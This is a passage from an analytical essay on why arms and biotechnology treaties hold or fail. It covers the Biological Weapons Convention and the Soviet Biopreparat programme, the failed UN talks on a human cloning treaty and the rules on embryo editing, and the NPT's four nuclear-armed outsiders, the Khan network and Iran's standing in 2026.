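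Biopreparat came to light when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described what it did. The British and American governments raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, and didn't tell the convention's other members. They wanted his cooperation on nuclear arms and the future of Germany, and they probably feared that a public row would weaken him. In January 1991 a joint British and American team visited four sites, but their hosts kept them out of some rooms.

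In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted that the programme had existed and ordered an end to it. Russia promised to let British and American experts visit its sites, but the visits stopped within a few years and never reached the army's main laboratories. The US State Department has said in recent annual reports that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

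No member took the Soviet programme to the Security Council or left the treaty over it. The United States even paid to dismantle the programme's plant at Stepnogorsk.

In the earlier ten-state example, a government that gives next year half the weight of this year keeps its word only if the others would have a nearly 40% chance of noticing cheating each year. The Soviet programme ran for about sixteen years before a defector exposed it, which suggests a chance closer to 6% a year, if a single case is any guide. The example also assumes that everyone abandons the treaty once they notice cheating. Nobody abandoned it over the Soviet programme, so the Soviet government lost very little by being found out.

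Alibek's memoir describes another problem with having no inspectors. His superiors told him that the Americans were cheating too, and he believed it until he toured American sites in December 1991. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969 but had no accepted way to prove it to the people building the Soviet ones.

### Would inspectors have caught it?

After the Soviet collapse, members tried to add inspections. A United Nations working paper from a special conference in 1994 records general support for a legally binding agreement with declarations, visits, inspections and investigations. Negotiators began work on it in 1995, but in July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose American defence research and company secrets. At that year's review conference, American delegates proposed ending the negotiators' mandate,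 and the conference adjourned for a year.

A hypothetical example shows the force of the first American argument. Suppose that 10,000 laboratories worldwide could make a biological weapon and five of them secretly do. Inspectors visit 100 randomly chosen laboratories a year, recognise a weapons laboratory half the time, and wrongly suspect an innocent one 2% of the time. They have about a 2.5% chance of catching any of the five each year, so they would take about 40 years on average to catch the first. By then they would have wrongly suspected about 80 innocent laboratories.

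But inspectors can use tips to choose which laboratories to visit. If a defector narrowed the list to 50, including all five guilty ones, a single round of visits would almost certainly expose at least one of the five and produce about one false accusation. The right to inspect is therefore most useful to a government that already has a tip, as Britain did after Pasechnik defected in 1989. A permanent inspectorate would have given Britain and the United States a way to follow up his account without relying on Gorbachev's goodwill.

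The remaining objection concerns the purpose test. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that some specialists increasingly think true verification may be impossible, because an observer can't immediately tell work on a medicine from covert work on a weapon. They may be right about small programmes, but an observer would have a better chance with a programme that had 300 tonnes of capacity.

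### The talks since 2022

Members largely avoided the subject of verification for two decades. In 2022 they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Its seven topics include compliance and verification, and its work could lead to legally binding measures. Like the review conferences, it decides by consensus.

In September 2025, President Trump surprised the other members by telling the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention through an AI system for verification "that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea brilliant, and Fluegel urged diplomats to treat it as a political opportunity, whatever its technical merits.

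The American government published no plan, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a sceptical account on a specialist blog. In December an American under-secretary of state told delegates in Geneva that AI could help governments fill in their declarations, flag worrying research and screen DNA orders. He mentioned verification separately, without linking it to AI. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that software could help members collect and compare information but can't create a verification regime they haven't agreed to. Even a perfect analyst would have learned little from a Soviet declaration that omitted the weapons.

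The members' annual meeting opened and closed on the same day as the American briefing, and couldn't agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure (BWC Meeting of States Parties, *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties*, 2025). CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) attributes the failure to agree to procedural objections from Russia, which had raised the same ones in the previous two years.

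By late August 2026 the working group had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of its draft report and had five working days left (CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026)). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the process risked "imploding" without agreement. The hardest dispute was over exports. Some states want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others want to keep the right to refuse sales that might help a weapons programme, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). The United States also questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification.

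The group scheduled its last session for 7 to 11 December 2026, and members will consider the results at a review conference in 2027. Even complete success would not bring inspectors soon, because the draft would create bodies for scientific advice and technical assistance but leave verification to another working group for discussion. A United Nations transcript shows that the diplomat who proposed the new group's agenda kept it general on purpose.

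### Why governments stay in

Staying in the convention places almost no burden on members. UNODA estimates that if all eight states outside it joined, their combined dues would be less than $17,500 a year, most of it owed by Israel. Members can do defensive research, face no inspections, and can run a secret programme for years, as the Soviet Union did. Leaving would arouse suspicion, so even a state that cheats is better off staying in. Negotiators have only once produced a text that would have increased the burden, and the United States rejected it.

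This explains the membership, but not why so few members seem to have built the weapons. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) calls this an underlying success and gives the convention much of the credit. The convention's role is hard to check because Britain and the United States had stopped making biological weapons before it took effect. The Soviet programme grew so large afterwards that the world probably had more people working on these weapons in the 1980s than in 1969.

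The most obvious reason for restraint is that biological weapons have limited military use. Germs take days to make anyone ill, the wind can carry them the wrong way, and a government with nuclear weapons has a more reliable threat. Some governments evidently disagreed. South Africa, a member, ran a small programme in the 1980s. Iraq, which had signed but not ratified, filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin before the 1991 Gulf War. It had used chemical weapons against Iran for years, but it never fired the biological ones, probably partly because it feared American retaliation.

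There is also some evidence that moral revulsion has helped the convention last. Governments parade nuclear missiles, but none boasts of its germ weapons, and even the Soviet Union hid its own. Still, many thousands of Soviet scientists worked on those weapons, and similar revulsion against chemical weapons didn't stop Iraq from using them.

The treaty may have lasted partly because its members rarely saw anyone cheat, but that probably isn't the main reason. After Yeltsin admitted to the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1992, no member left, and dozens of states have joined since. This is weak evidence, because he was closing the programme at the time. The American response in 1980 is stronger evidence. The US government suspected the Soviet Union of cheating, at a tense point in the Cold War, and still didn't restart its own biological weapons programme. But it had thousands of nuclear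 warheads and could do without biological weapons, which again suggests that their limited usefulness helped the treaty last.

States therefore seem to stay in the convention mainly because membership requires little of them, and most seem to comply mainly because biological weapons have limited use. Revulsion probably helps, but its effect is hard to separate from the effect of limited usefulness, because states can easily condemn a weapon they don't want.

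Future events could help distinguish between these explanations. If someone developed a germ that spared the attacker's own troops, the limited usefulness of biological weapons would no longer restrain governments, and any that still abstained would probably do so out of revulsion or fear of exposure. Proof that a country was cheating during a conflict with a neighbour that has no nuclear weapons would test whether the treaty can survive visible violations much more severely than 1980 did. If members accepted burdensome inspections and stayed, how little the treaty demands of them would look less important than it does now.

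Governments that considered biological weapons and rejected them must have recorded their reasons. Those records would show whether officials worried that wind made the weapons hard to control, had moral objections or feared getting caught. Records from governments that went ahead would also help, especially any showing whether Soviet leaders ever considered leaving the treaty, but the Russian army's files on the Soviet programme remain closed.

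## Did broad agreement keep human cloning from happening?

Nearly every government opposes cloning a person, and there is no proof that anyone has done it. But as with biological weapons, few people wanted what the rules forbade, so it is hard to tell how much difference the rules made.

To clone a mammal, scientists remove an egg's nucleus, which holds most of its DNA, and fuse the egg with a body cell from the animal they want to copy. A jolt of electricity then starts the egg dividing like a fertilised egg. Biologists call this somatic cell nuclear transfer. In reproductive cloning, someone puts the embryo into a womb, and the newborn has the same nuclear DNA as the body cell's donor. Researchers in Scotland produced the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, Dolly the sheep, in 1996. In research cloning (also called therapeutic cloning), scientists make the embryo in the same way but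 take it apart after five or six days for its stem cells, from which they hoped to grow tissue that a patient's immune system would accept.

Research cloning and reproductive cloning are identical until the embryo is several days old, so a laboratory that masters research cloning has learned much of what it would need to clone a baby.

### The treaty talks

In 2001 France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly to negotiate a treaty against reproductive cloning. A rival group, led by Costa Rica and backed by the United States, wanted to ban research cloning as well. The 191 member states split between two resolutions (McCook, *UN proposes cloning compromise*). Some states feared that a ban on reproductive cloning alone would implicitly endorse research cloning (Langlois 2017, *The global governance of human cloning*). Such a ban would also, in effect, require scientists to destroy every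 cloned embryo they made, which people who think life begins at fertilisation could hardly support. Countries that wanted the research couldn't accept a total ban.

After four years the Assembly gave up on a treaty and adopted a non-binding declaration on 8 March 2005, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It called on states to prohibit cloning people in any way that was "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Both camps could interpret this wording to suit their positions. According to the United Nations press release on the vote, China, India, France and Britain all voted against the text while declaring their opposition to reproductive cloning. Singapore's delegate said that states still agreed unanimously on banning reproductive cloning, and complained that others had "hijacked" the original initiative.

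The talks failed because one camp wouldn't agree to a ban on cloning babies, which every government supported, unless it also covered cloning embryos for research, which governments disagreed about. Free-riding doesn't explain the failure, because no government at the talks wanted to clone babies while the others refrained.

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, tried again from 2008. Its working group recommended a treaty, abandoned the idea the next year and then took it up again, but UNESCO dropped the matter in 2011. Germany had proposed a treaty in 2001, but in 2010 it preferred to leave things as they were. Langlois reports that support for a ban had grown by 2015 but that there had been no practical progress.

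### Which countries ban it

Counts of national bans are old and differ slightly. United Nations University (2007) counted more than 50 countries that had made human cloning illegal. The Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that campaigns for such bans, gives "some five dozen" in *Cellular reprogramming and bans on reproductive cloning*. By either count, more than two thirds of the world's countries have no specific law.

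A country without a cloning statute may still prohibit cloning by other means. *Variations and voids*, a 2004 legal survey of 30 countries, lists China as having no legislation but prohibiting reproductive cloning by ministerial regulation. China later made it a crime to implant a cloned human embryo, from March 2021. Some statutes, however, cover less than they seem to. Most statutes define cloning as nuclear transfer, but in 2009 Chinese scientists grew whole mice from reprogrammed skin cells without using that technique.

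The United States has no federal statute banning human cloning. The House of Representatives passed bills against all human cloning in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate, like the UN, could not agree on research cloning. Some states, including California, have their own bans. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, also claims authority over any attempt to clone a person. Greely (2020), in *Human reproductive cloning*, describes how the agency used this authority to stop a laboratory in West Virginia run by Clonaid, a company set up by the Raëlians, a religious group who believed that aliens had commanded them to clone people.

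Clonaid moved to the Bahamas. In December 2002 it announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve, and by 2004 it claimed 14 clones. It never let anyone independent test the children, and hardly anyone believes its claims. The restriction pushed the work abroad, but the work almost certainly produced no clones.

### Why there are no clones

For many years the main obstacle was that nobody knew how to clone a human. Soon after Dolly, several people announced that they would do it, and a South Korean team's 2004 claim to have cloned human embryos turned out to be fraudulent. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon used more than 15,000 monkey eggs trying to clone primate embryos, and didn't report cloned human embryos that survived long enough to yield stem cells until 2013. Most of the laws date from before then, and they can't have prevented much while nobody could do what they banned.

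Experiments on monkeys give the best idea of what cloning a person would involve. In January 2018 a team in Shanghai reported the first live monkeys cloned by nuclear transfer. According to Greely, about 80 embryos led to six pregnancies and two live births. Those clones came from fetal cells, but copying a grown person would require adult cells. When the team tried cells from adult monkeys, two infants were born and both died soon after birth.

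The next year, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer*, produced five clones from the cells of a young adult macaque. They transferred 325 embryos into 65 surrogate mothers, or 65 embryos and 13 surrogates for each birth. Doctors collect perhaps 10 to 20 eggs from a woman at a time in fertility treatment. At the macaque rate, one cloned baby would take the eggs of four to seven women, even if every egg became a usable embryo. Most of the 13 surrogates would go through a transfer, and perhaps a miscarriage, without having a baby.

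Later work suggests a way to improve these odds. A cloned embryo's outer cells, which form the placenta, often develop badly. In January 2024 Chinese researchers reported in *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application* that they had moved the inner cells of a cloned rhesus monkey embryo into an ordinary embryo whose own inner cells they had removed. The clone grew with a normal placenta and was alive at 17 months. But that is one animal, and each attempt on a human would also use up an ordinary embryo.

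A low success rate deters careful people more than reckless ones, so it can't be the whole explanation. Professional condemnation probably also helped prevent human cloning. The world's science academies, through their joint network, called for a worldwide ban on reproductive cloning that would still allow research (IAP (2013)). Mitalipov, who worked in a country with no federal cloning statute, never tried to start a pregnancy with his embryos. A scientist who did would risk losing his job, grants and access to journals, even if no law forbade it.

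Demand was also weak. Most infertile couples can have a child through IVF or donated eggs or sperm, and few want a copy of one parent. Scientists also had less reason to clone human embryos after researchers learned in 2006 and 2007 to turn ordinary skin cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells. Greely still calls the absence of any attempt "a real mystery", because grieving parents and vain billionaires might want clones, companies clone dogs and polo ponies, and many countries never passed a ban.

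The people who wanted to clone a baby lacked the expertise, which belonged to scientists who didn't want to. Laws against cloning may have helped keep these groups apart, since it is harder to hire a good embryologist for a project that could send her to prison. But it is hard to credit the law with more than that. Some observers expected cloning firms to gather in countries without such laws. Center for Public Integrity's *A human rights issue* quotes a researcher who named Russia, Albania and Armenia, among others, as likely destinations. No verified human clone has come from any of them or from anywhere else, and Lin (2026), in *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning*, still finds no scientific evidence of one.

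If laws had been the main restraint, we would expect to find human clones in the countries without them. There are no human clones in countries with or without such laws, but this is a weak test because most countries without laws also lack the laboratories to do it. The leakage formula doesn't help either, because if nobody would have cloned a person anyway, the bans caused no reduction to divide by.

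### Editing embryos

Heritable genome editing is a better test because more people want it. It means changing the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an early embryo, so that the child carries the change in every cell and can pass it on. Researchers mostly use CRISPR, a tool that finds a chosen stretch of DNA and cuts it.

Disapproval of heritable embryo editing is about as broad as disapproval of cloning. Françoise Baylis and three colleagues surveyed 106 countries in 2020 and found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions. None expressly permitted it. According to Genetic Literacy Project's summary of the survey, *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (2021), 11 countries expressly allowed scientists to edit embryos in the laboratory and 23 forbade it. At least one country, South Africa, has since become harder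 to classify, because its 2024 research guidelines set conditions for heritable editing and lawyers disagree about whether its health legislation forbids it.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and a third child followed. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene that HIV usually depends on to infect cells, because the fathers had the virus. Doctors could already prevent such infections by washing the sperm, so the girls faced the risks of editing for very little benefit. At the end of 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and a large fine for practising medicine illegally. It had to use that charge because China's rules against implanting edited embryos carried no criminal penalty. The 2021 law on cloned embryos also covers edited ones.

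So the first known violation came from one of the most capable countries, where the practice was already forbidden. No other births from edited embryos are publicly known. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos for deaf couples, but Russia's health ministry called this premature and he did not go ahead.

The demand for embryo editing comes mainly from families with inherited diseases. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes a woman with a mutation that causes bowel cancer, who lost most of her large intestine at 13. Each of her embryos has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation, and doctors can test them and choose one without it. If a round of IVF produces three embryos, there is a one-in-eight chance that all of them carry the mutation. Several rounds gave her one healthy embryo, and she miscarried.

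For most such couples, though, testing is enough. A few, such as couples in which both partners have cystic fibrosis, can have an unaffected child of their own only through editing. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, told NPR that he thinks the companies in this field are really after "embryo — and thus ultimately baby — improvement". That market could be much larger than the one for preventing disease.

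### The American rider and the search for other countries

Since December 2015, a single clause in the annual US spending law has kept edited embryos out of clinical trials. Normally, a company that wants to test a treatment on people applies to the FDA and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. The clause bars the FDA from spending money even to acknowledge an application that involves a heritable change to an embryo, so any such application counts as never received and the 30 days never start. The clause, known as a rider, lapses unless Congress renews it each year. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped it, but the full committee soon put it back.

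The rider doesn't stop privately funded laboratories from editing embryos that nobody will implant. By 2025, three American start-ups had entered the field: Preventive in San Francisco, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that they were considering eventually using edited embryos to start pregnancies, and that firms might offer the service in countries with laxer laws. Lucas Harrington, who later co-founded Preventive, estimated in 2024 that the procedure could cost as little as a few thousand dollars.

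Preventive has raised $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and his husband. According to Bibaleze.si's *Otroci po naročilu*, a Slovenian summary of reports in the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Independent*, the company considered doing early research in the United Arab Emirates. Harrington replied that Preventive has no present plans to implant an edited embryo and will publish its safety results, good or bad, before considering a trial. Press coverage has also mentioned Honduras as a possible site, but the evidence for this is weaker. The United Arab Emirates and Honduras both voted for the 2005 declaration, which also asked states to prohibit genetic engineering that may be contrary to human dignity.

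Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out. One of them, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics, which in September was testing gene editors in New York on stem cells from donated embryos. She told NPR that she hopes to gather enough data to persuade Congress to lift the rider and foreign regulators to follow. Alta Charo, a bioethicist and lawyer, told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism" will come next.

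U.S. restrictions did not stop the use of a technique related to cloning. In 2015 John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, treated a woman who carried a fatal disease in her mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy and have their own DNA. He moved the nucleus of her egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria, and did the embryo transfer in Mexico because he couldn't legally do it in the United States. A boy was born in April 2016. The FDA told Zhang in 2017 to stop marketing the procedure to Americans, but by then other clinics abroad were offering it.

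Each of these treatments needed only one willing doctor and one country that wouldn't interfere. A restricting country also can't use access to its market as leverage, as it did with supersonic aircraft, because the customer travels to the clinic and comes home with a child, whom no government will turn away. It could punish the parents instead, as Italy has threatened since 2024 to do to citizens who hire a surrogate abroad. But prosecutors would need evidence from the foreign clinic, because a carefully corrected gene can look just like a naturally inherited one.

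## How much damage have a few outsiders done to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has lasted since 1970 with several nuclear-armed states outside it, partly because nuclear weapons are so hard to get. A government that wants one needs a large industry, years of work and some way of coping with the anger of the great powers, whereas a couple who want an edited embryo need only one willing doctor and one permissive country. India's bomb did push Pakistan to build one, and a Pakistani smuggling ring then sold bomb-making technology to three other governments. But the general rush for nuclear weapons that people feared in the 1960s never happened.

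### The bargain

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1969). Only the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China qualify. Article I forbids these five to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone (United Nations, *Treaty Text*, 2010), and every other member promises never to acquire them.

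In return, the other members get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate in good faith on disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline for it. In January 2025 the world still had 12,241 nuclear warheads, about 90% of them American or Russian, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The main benefit for most members is probably that their neighbours have also promised not to acquire nuclear weapons.

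India objected to the two classes from the start. The IAEA's record of the 1968 vote in the UN General Assembly lists four states against the treaty and 21 abstaining, including India, Brazil, Argentina and France. All 25 except India have since joined. Israel and Pakistan voted for the text but never signed it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the promise through a system called safeguards. Each member without nuclear weapons declares all its nuclear material. Inspectors count it, seal containers and install cameras so that they would notice any missing material before the state could make it into a bomb. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, or 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one weapon.

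Checking declared material can't reveal an undeclared factory. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq, a member, had hidden a large weapons programme, part of it at a complex they had been visiting for years. In 1997 the agency drew up an Additional Protocol that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites. Most members have accepted it, but it is voluntary.

### Nine nuclear powers instead of twenty

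In March 1963 there were four nuclear powers. President John F. Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten by 1970, as Time's *Week of Mar. 29, 1963* recalls. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, added that there might be 15 or 20 by 1975. There are nine today. Five are the states the treaty permits, and the other four are outside it:

| State | Relation to the treaty | Nuclear weapons |
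|---|---|---|
| India | Never signed | First test in 1974 |
| Israel | Never signed | Probably since about 1967, never confirmed |
| Pakistan | Never signed | Able to build them by the late 1980s, first test in 1998 |
| North Korea | Joined in 1985, announced its exit in 2003 | First test in 2006 |
| South Sudan | Independent since 2011, has not joined | None |

Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and had reason to stress the danger, so his figures aren't a forecast of what would have happened without the treaty. The gap between nine and twenty therefore can't measure the treaty's effect, though many people at the time did expect nuclear weapons to spread much further than they have.

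A member may leave the treaty with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, after inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium, but suspended the withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and needed to give only one more day's notice. Việt Nam News' *11th NPT Review Conference under Việt Nam’s presidency concludes* (2026) repeats the usual count of 191 members, which still includes North Korea because the other members have never agreed on whether its withdrawal was valid.

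### A neighbour's bomb

An outsider's weapons can make its neighbours want their own. China defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb two years later. India tested one in May 1974 and called the test a peaceful explosion. Pakistan's leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, had already asked his scientists for a bomb in January 1972, weeks after India helped East Pakistan break away as Bangladesh. The Indian test made Pakistan's existing programme much more urgent. When India tested again in May 1998, Pakistan followed within three weeks.

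The other outsiders have not set off a similar chain. Iraq, Libya and Syria, all members of the treaty, sought nuclear weapons, probably partly because of Israel's arsenal, but none succeeded. Israel does not accept the treaty's ban on acquiring nuclear weapons, but it has enforced that ban on others in the Middle East. Its aircraft destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. The treaty's members have often condemned such attacks. Japan and South Korea have lived beside a nuclear-armed North Korea for twenty years without building a bomb.

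### Khan's customers

An outsider can also sell what it knows. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch company that served a European uranium enrichment business. He copied designs for the business's centrifuges and took them to Pakistan. Centrifuges spin uranium gas fast enough to separate the lighter uranium-235 from the rest, and Pakistan used the designs to make material for its bombs.

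From about 1987, Khan and his partners sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, all of which belonged to the treaty when they began buying. The knowledge came from Pakistan, but many of the workshops and middlemen were in member states, including Malaysia, Switzerland and South Africa. Dubai was the trading hub. Weak export controls in member states therefore helped the network almost as much as Pakistan's refusal to join the treaty.

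Libya ordered nearly everything it would need, including drawings of a bomb. In October 2003 American and allied officials seized a cargo of centrifuge parts bound for Libya, and in December Libya gave up its programme. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and the president pardoned him the next day. How much Pakistan's government knew is still disputed.

Khan's sales helped Libya and North Korea less than one might expect. Libya had run only a handful of centrifuges when it gave up its weapons program, which suggests that a country without experienced engineers can't build a bomb just by buying the equipment. North Korea made its first weapons from plutonium produced in its own reactor, and Khan's machines probably helped it add a second route, enriched uranium, later. Iran gained the most. It based its first centrifuges on Khan's design and then built a large enrichment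 industry, which is now the cause of the treaty's worst crisis.

### India's exemption

India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, the main exporters of nuclear technology set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992 its members agreed to sell nuclear fuel and reactors only to countries that put all their nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards, so a state that kept weapons had to go without foreign fuel.

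In September 2008 the group exempted India at the request of the United States, which wanted India as a partner against a rising China. India agreed to open its civilian reactors to inspectors and continue its moratorium on testing, but kept its military sites closed. Supporters argued that inspectors would see more of India's industry than before. Opponents replied that the treaty's members had given up weapons partly in exchange for peaceful technology, and that India was now getting the technology while keeping its weapons.

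Imported fuel could also help India make bombs, even if all of it goes to power stations. Suppose a country mines 300 tonnes of uranium a year, burns 280 in power stations and uses 20 for weapons. If it then imports 200 tonnes for the power stations, it could use up to 220 tonnes of its own for weapons, as long as it has the plants to process them.

India doesn't seem to have done this on a large scale. Outside estimates put its arsenal at roughly 60 to 70 warheads in 2008 and about 180 in 2025. Pakistan's grew about as fast without an exemption, from roughly 60 to 170. The damage to the rules is clearer. China soon agreed to sell Pakistan two more reactors, claiming that an older contract allowed the sale. Pakistan also cited the Indian deal when it blocked talks on a treaty to stop making bomb material. No member left the NPT over the exemption, but Iranian officials have often cited it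 as proof of a double standard.

### The states that gave weapons up

More states have abandoned nuclear weapons or weapons programmes since 1970 than have acquired weapons. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991. Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range warheads from the Soviet Union, though Moscow held the codes needed to launch them. Ukraine joined in 1994 in return for money, reactor fuel and assurances about its borders, and sent the warheads to Russia. Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave theirs up. Argentina and Brazil, which both had secret enrichment plants under military rule, set up a joint inspectorate in 1991 and joined the treaty later that decade.

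South Africa, Argentina and Brazil stopped their nuclear weapons work before they joined the treaty, so it can't have caused those decisions. South Africa stopped because its white government was preparing to hand over power and Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola. Argentina and Brazil stopped because elected governments replaced the generals and no longer saw each other as enemies. The treaty did give all three a way to prove that they had stopped. It probably mattered more for Ukraine, because it did not allow any new nuclear-weapon states and the governments offering Ukraine money insisted that it join.

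### Did the treaty itself reduce proliferation?

Apart from the five states the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons, no state has tested one while it was a member. This is weaker evidence for the treaty than it seems, because states choose whether to join, and those that never wanted a bomb have the least reason to refuse.

An invented example shows how misleading the comparison can be. Suppose that ten of 100 states want nuclear weapons. The other 90 all join the treaty, and two of the ten join as cover. Half the states that want a weapon build one, whether or not they joined. One of the 92 members then builds a bomb, compared with four of the eight outsiders. Members would look about 98% less likely to build one, even though the treaty had no effect.

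Researchers have tried to correct for this by comparing states that are alike in other respects, such as threats, industry and alliances. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke concluded in 2007 that members were less likely to start weapons programmes, but that the treaty had not reduced proliferation worldwide. In 2016 Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu used the other treaties each state had joined to estimate how willing it was to bind itself, and compared members with similarly willing non-members. They still found that joining made a state considerably less likely to seek nuclear weapons.

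This is the better method, but a government's willingness to sign treaties in general isn't the same as its wish for a bomb. There are also very few cases. By most counts, ten states have built nuclear weapons, and six of them did so before the treaty opened for signature in 1968. Because that leaves only India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea, researchers mostly study weapons programmes instead, but the dates of secret programmes are uncertain.

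Comparing members with outsiders can also understate the treaty's effect. If a state outside the treaty drops its weapons plans because a rival has joined, the comparison misses the treaty's role in that decision. The treaty probably did reduce the number of weapons programmes, but nobody can say by how much.

### The 2026 Review Conference

Members review the treaty every five years or so, and a final document needs everyone's agreement. They last adopted one in 2010, according to Jiji Press's *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). On 22 May 2026, after a four-week review conference in New York, its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that there was no consensus and did not put the draft forward.

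The main obstacle to agreement at the 2026 review conference was a sentence saying that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) cites diplomats as saying that the American delegation insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran refused to accept it, and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Negotiators had already cut from the text any expression of concern about North Korea and a call for the United States and Russia to replace New START, the treaty limiting their arsenals, which expired in February 2026.

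Viet called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime". But the treaty's obligations don't depend on a final document, and members will meet for the next review in 2031. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that all three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue and argues that review conferences shouldn't focus on regional issues.

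Outsiders were only partly to blame for these failures. In 2015 the dispute was over a conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction, which largely concerned Israel. In 2022 Russia objected to wording about a nuclear power station it had seized in Ukraine, a member that had given up its warheads. Israel had attacked Iran before the 2026 failure, but so had the United States, which had helped write the treaty.

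### Iran at the end of 2026

Iran is still a member of the treaty, but inspectors no longer know where its most dangerous material is. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, in attacks that began a day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. They attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. An agreement in June to end the war did not lead to a final settlement, and in September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council (The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*).

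Since June 2025 the inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station. The agency can't verify the status of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, an Associated Press story in Daily Excelsior. Inspectors would normally check such material every month. If Iran enriched the uranium further, it could be enough for as many as ten bombs. (It contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, and the agency counts 25 kilograms per weapon.) The agency also doesn't know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan.

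Iran says that it can't resume inspections while the American president threatens further attacks. In a note to the agency, which the Young Journalists Club (2026) published in Persian, Iran argues that its safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime. It also warns that the United States, as a member of the agency's board, would see whatever inspectors learned and could use it to choose targets. These arguments are convenient for a government with something to hide, but the weakness in the system is real, because its designers didn't expect members to bomb the sites that inspectors visit.

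Some Iranian politicians want to leave the treaty. A fast-track bill to withdraw went to parliament during the war, and the lawmaker Ebrahim Rezaei said the treaty "has brought us no benefit" (Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*). On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the body of clerics that chooses the supreme leader, urged the authorities to consider withdrawing. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's top security council, said Iran could leave if hostilities resumed (Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026)). But on 23 November the foreign ministry's spokesman said he knew of no decision to leave and that Iran remained a party (TASS's *Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA*).

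In *نباید در دام ساخت بمب اتمی بیفتیم/ خطر جنگ دوباره جدی است*, Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian diplomat, argues that Iran should stay in the treaty because leaving to build a bomb could invite attack before it had a weapon that could deter one. Advocates of a bomb can point to North Korea, which left the treaty and has not been invaded, and to Ukraine, which gave up its warheads and was invaded. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because North Korea could already devastate Seoul with ordinary artillery. Iran also has much of an outsider's freedom while it stays in the treaty and keeps inspectors away.

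### Why the treaty could absorb four

The NPT has survived for 56 years, although four nuclear-armed states are now outside it. A fifth state outside the treaty has no use for a bomb. The four armed themselves one at a time over about four decades, so members never faced a sudden wave of new nuclear powers. Another arsenal makes the world more dangerous, but other countries still benefit from one another's restraint. Brazil, for example, is better off if Argentina has no bomb, whatever North Korea does.

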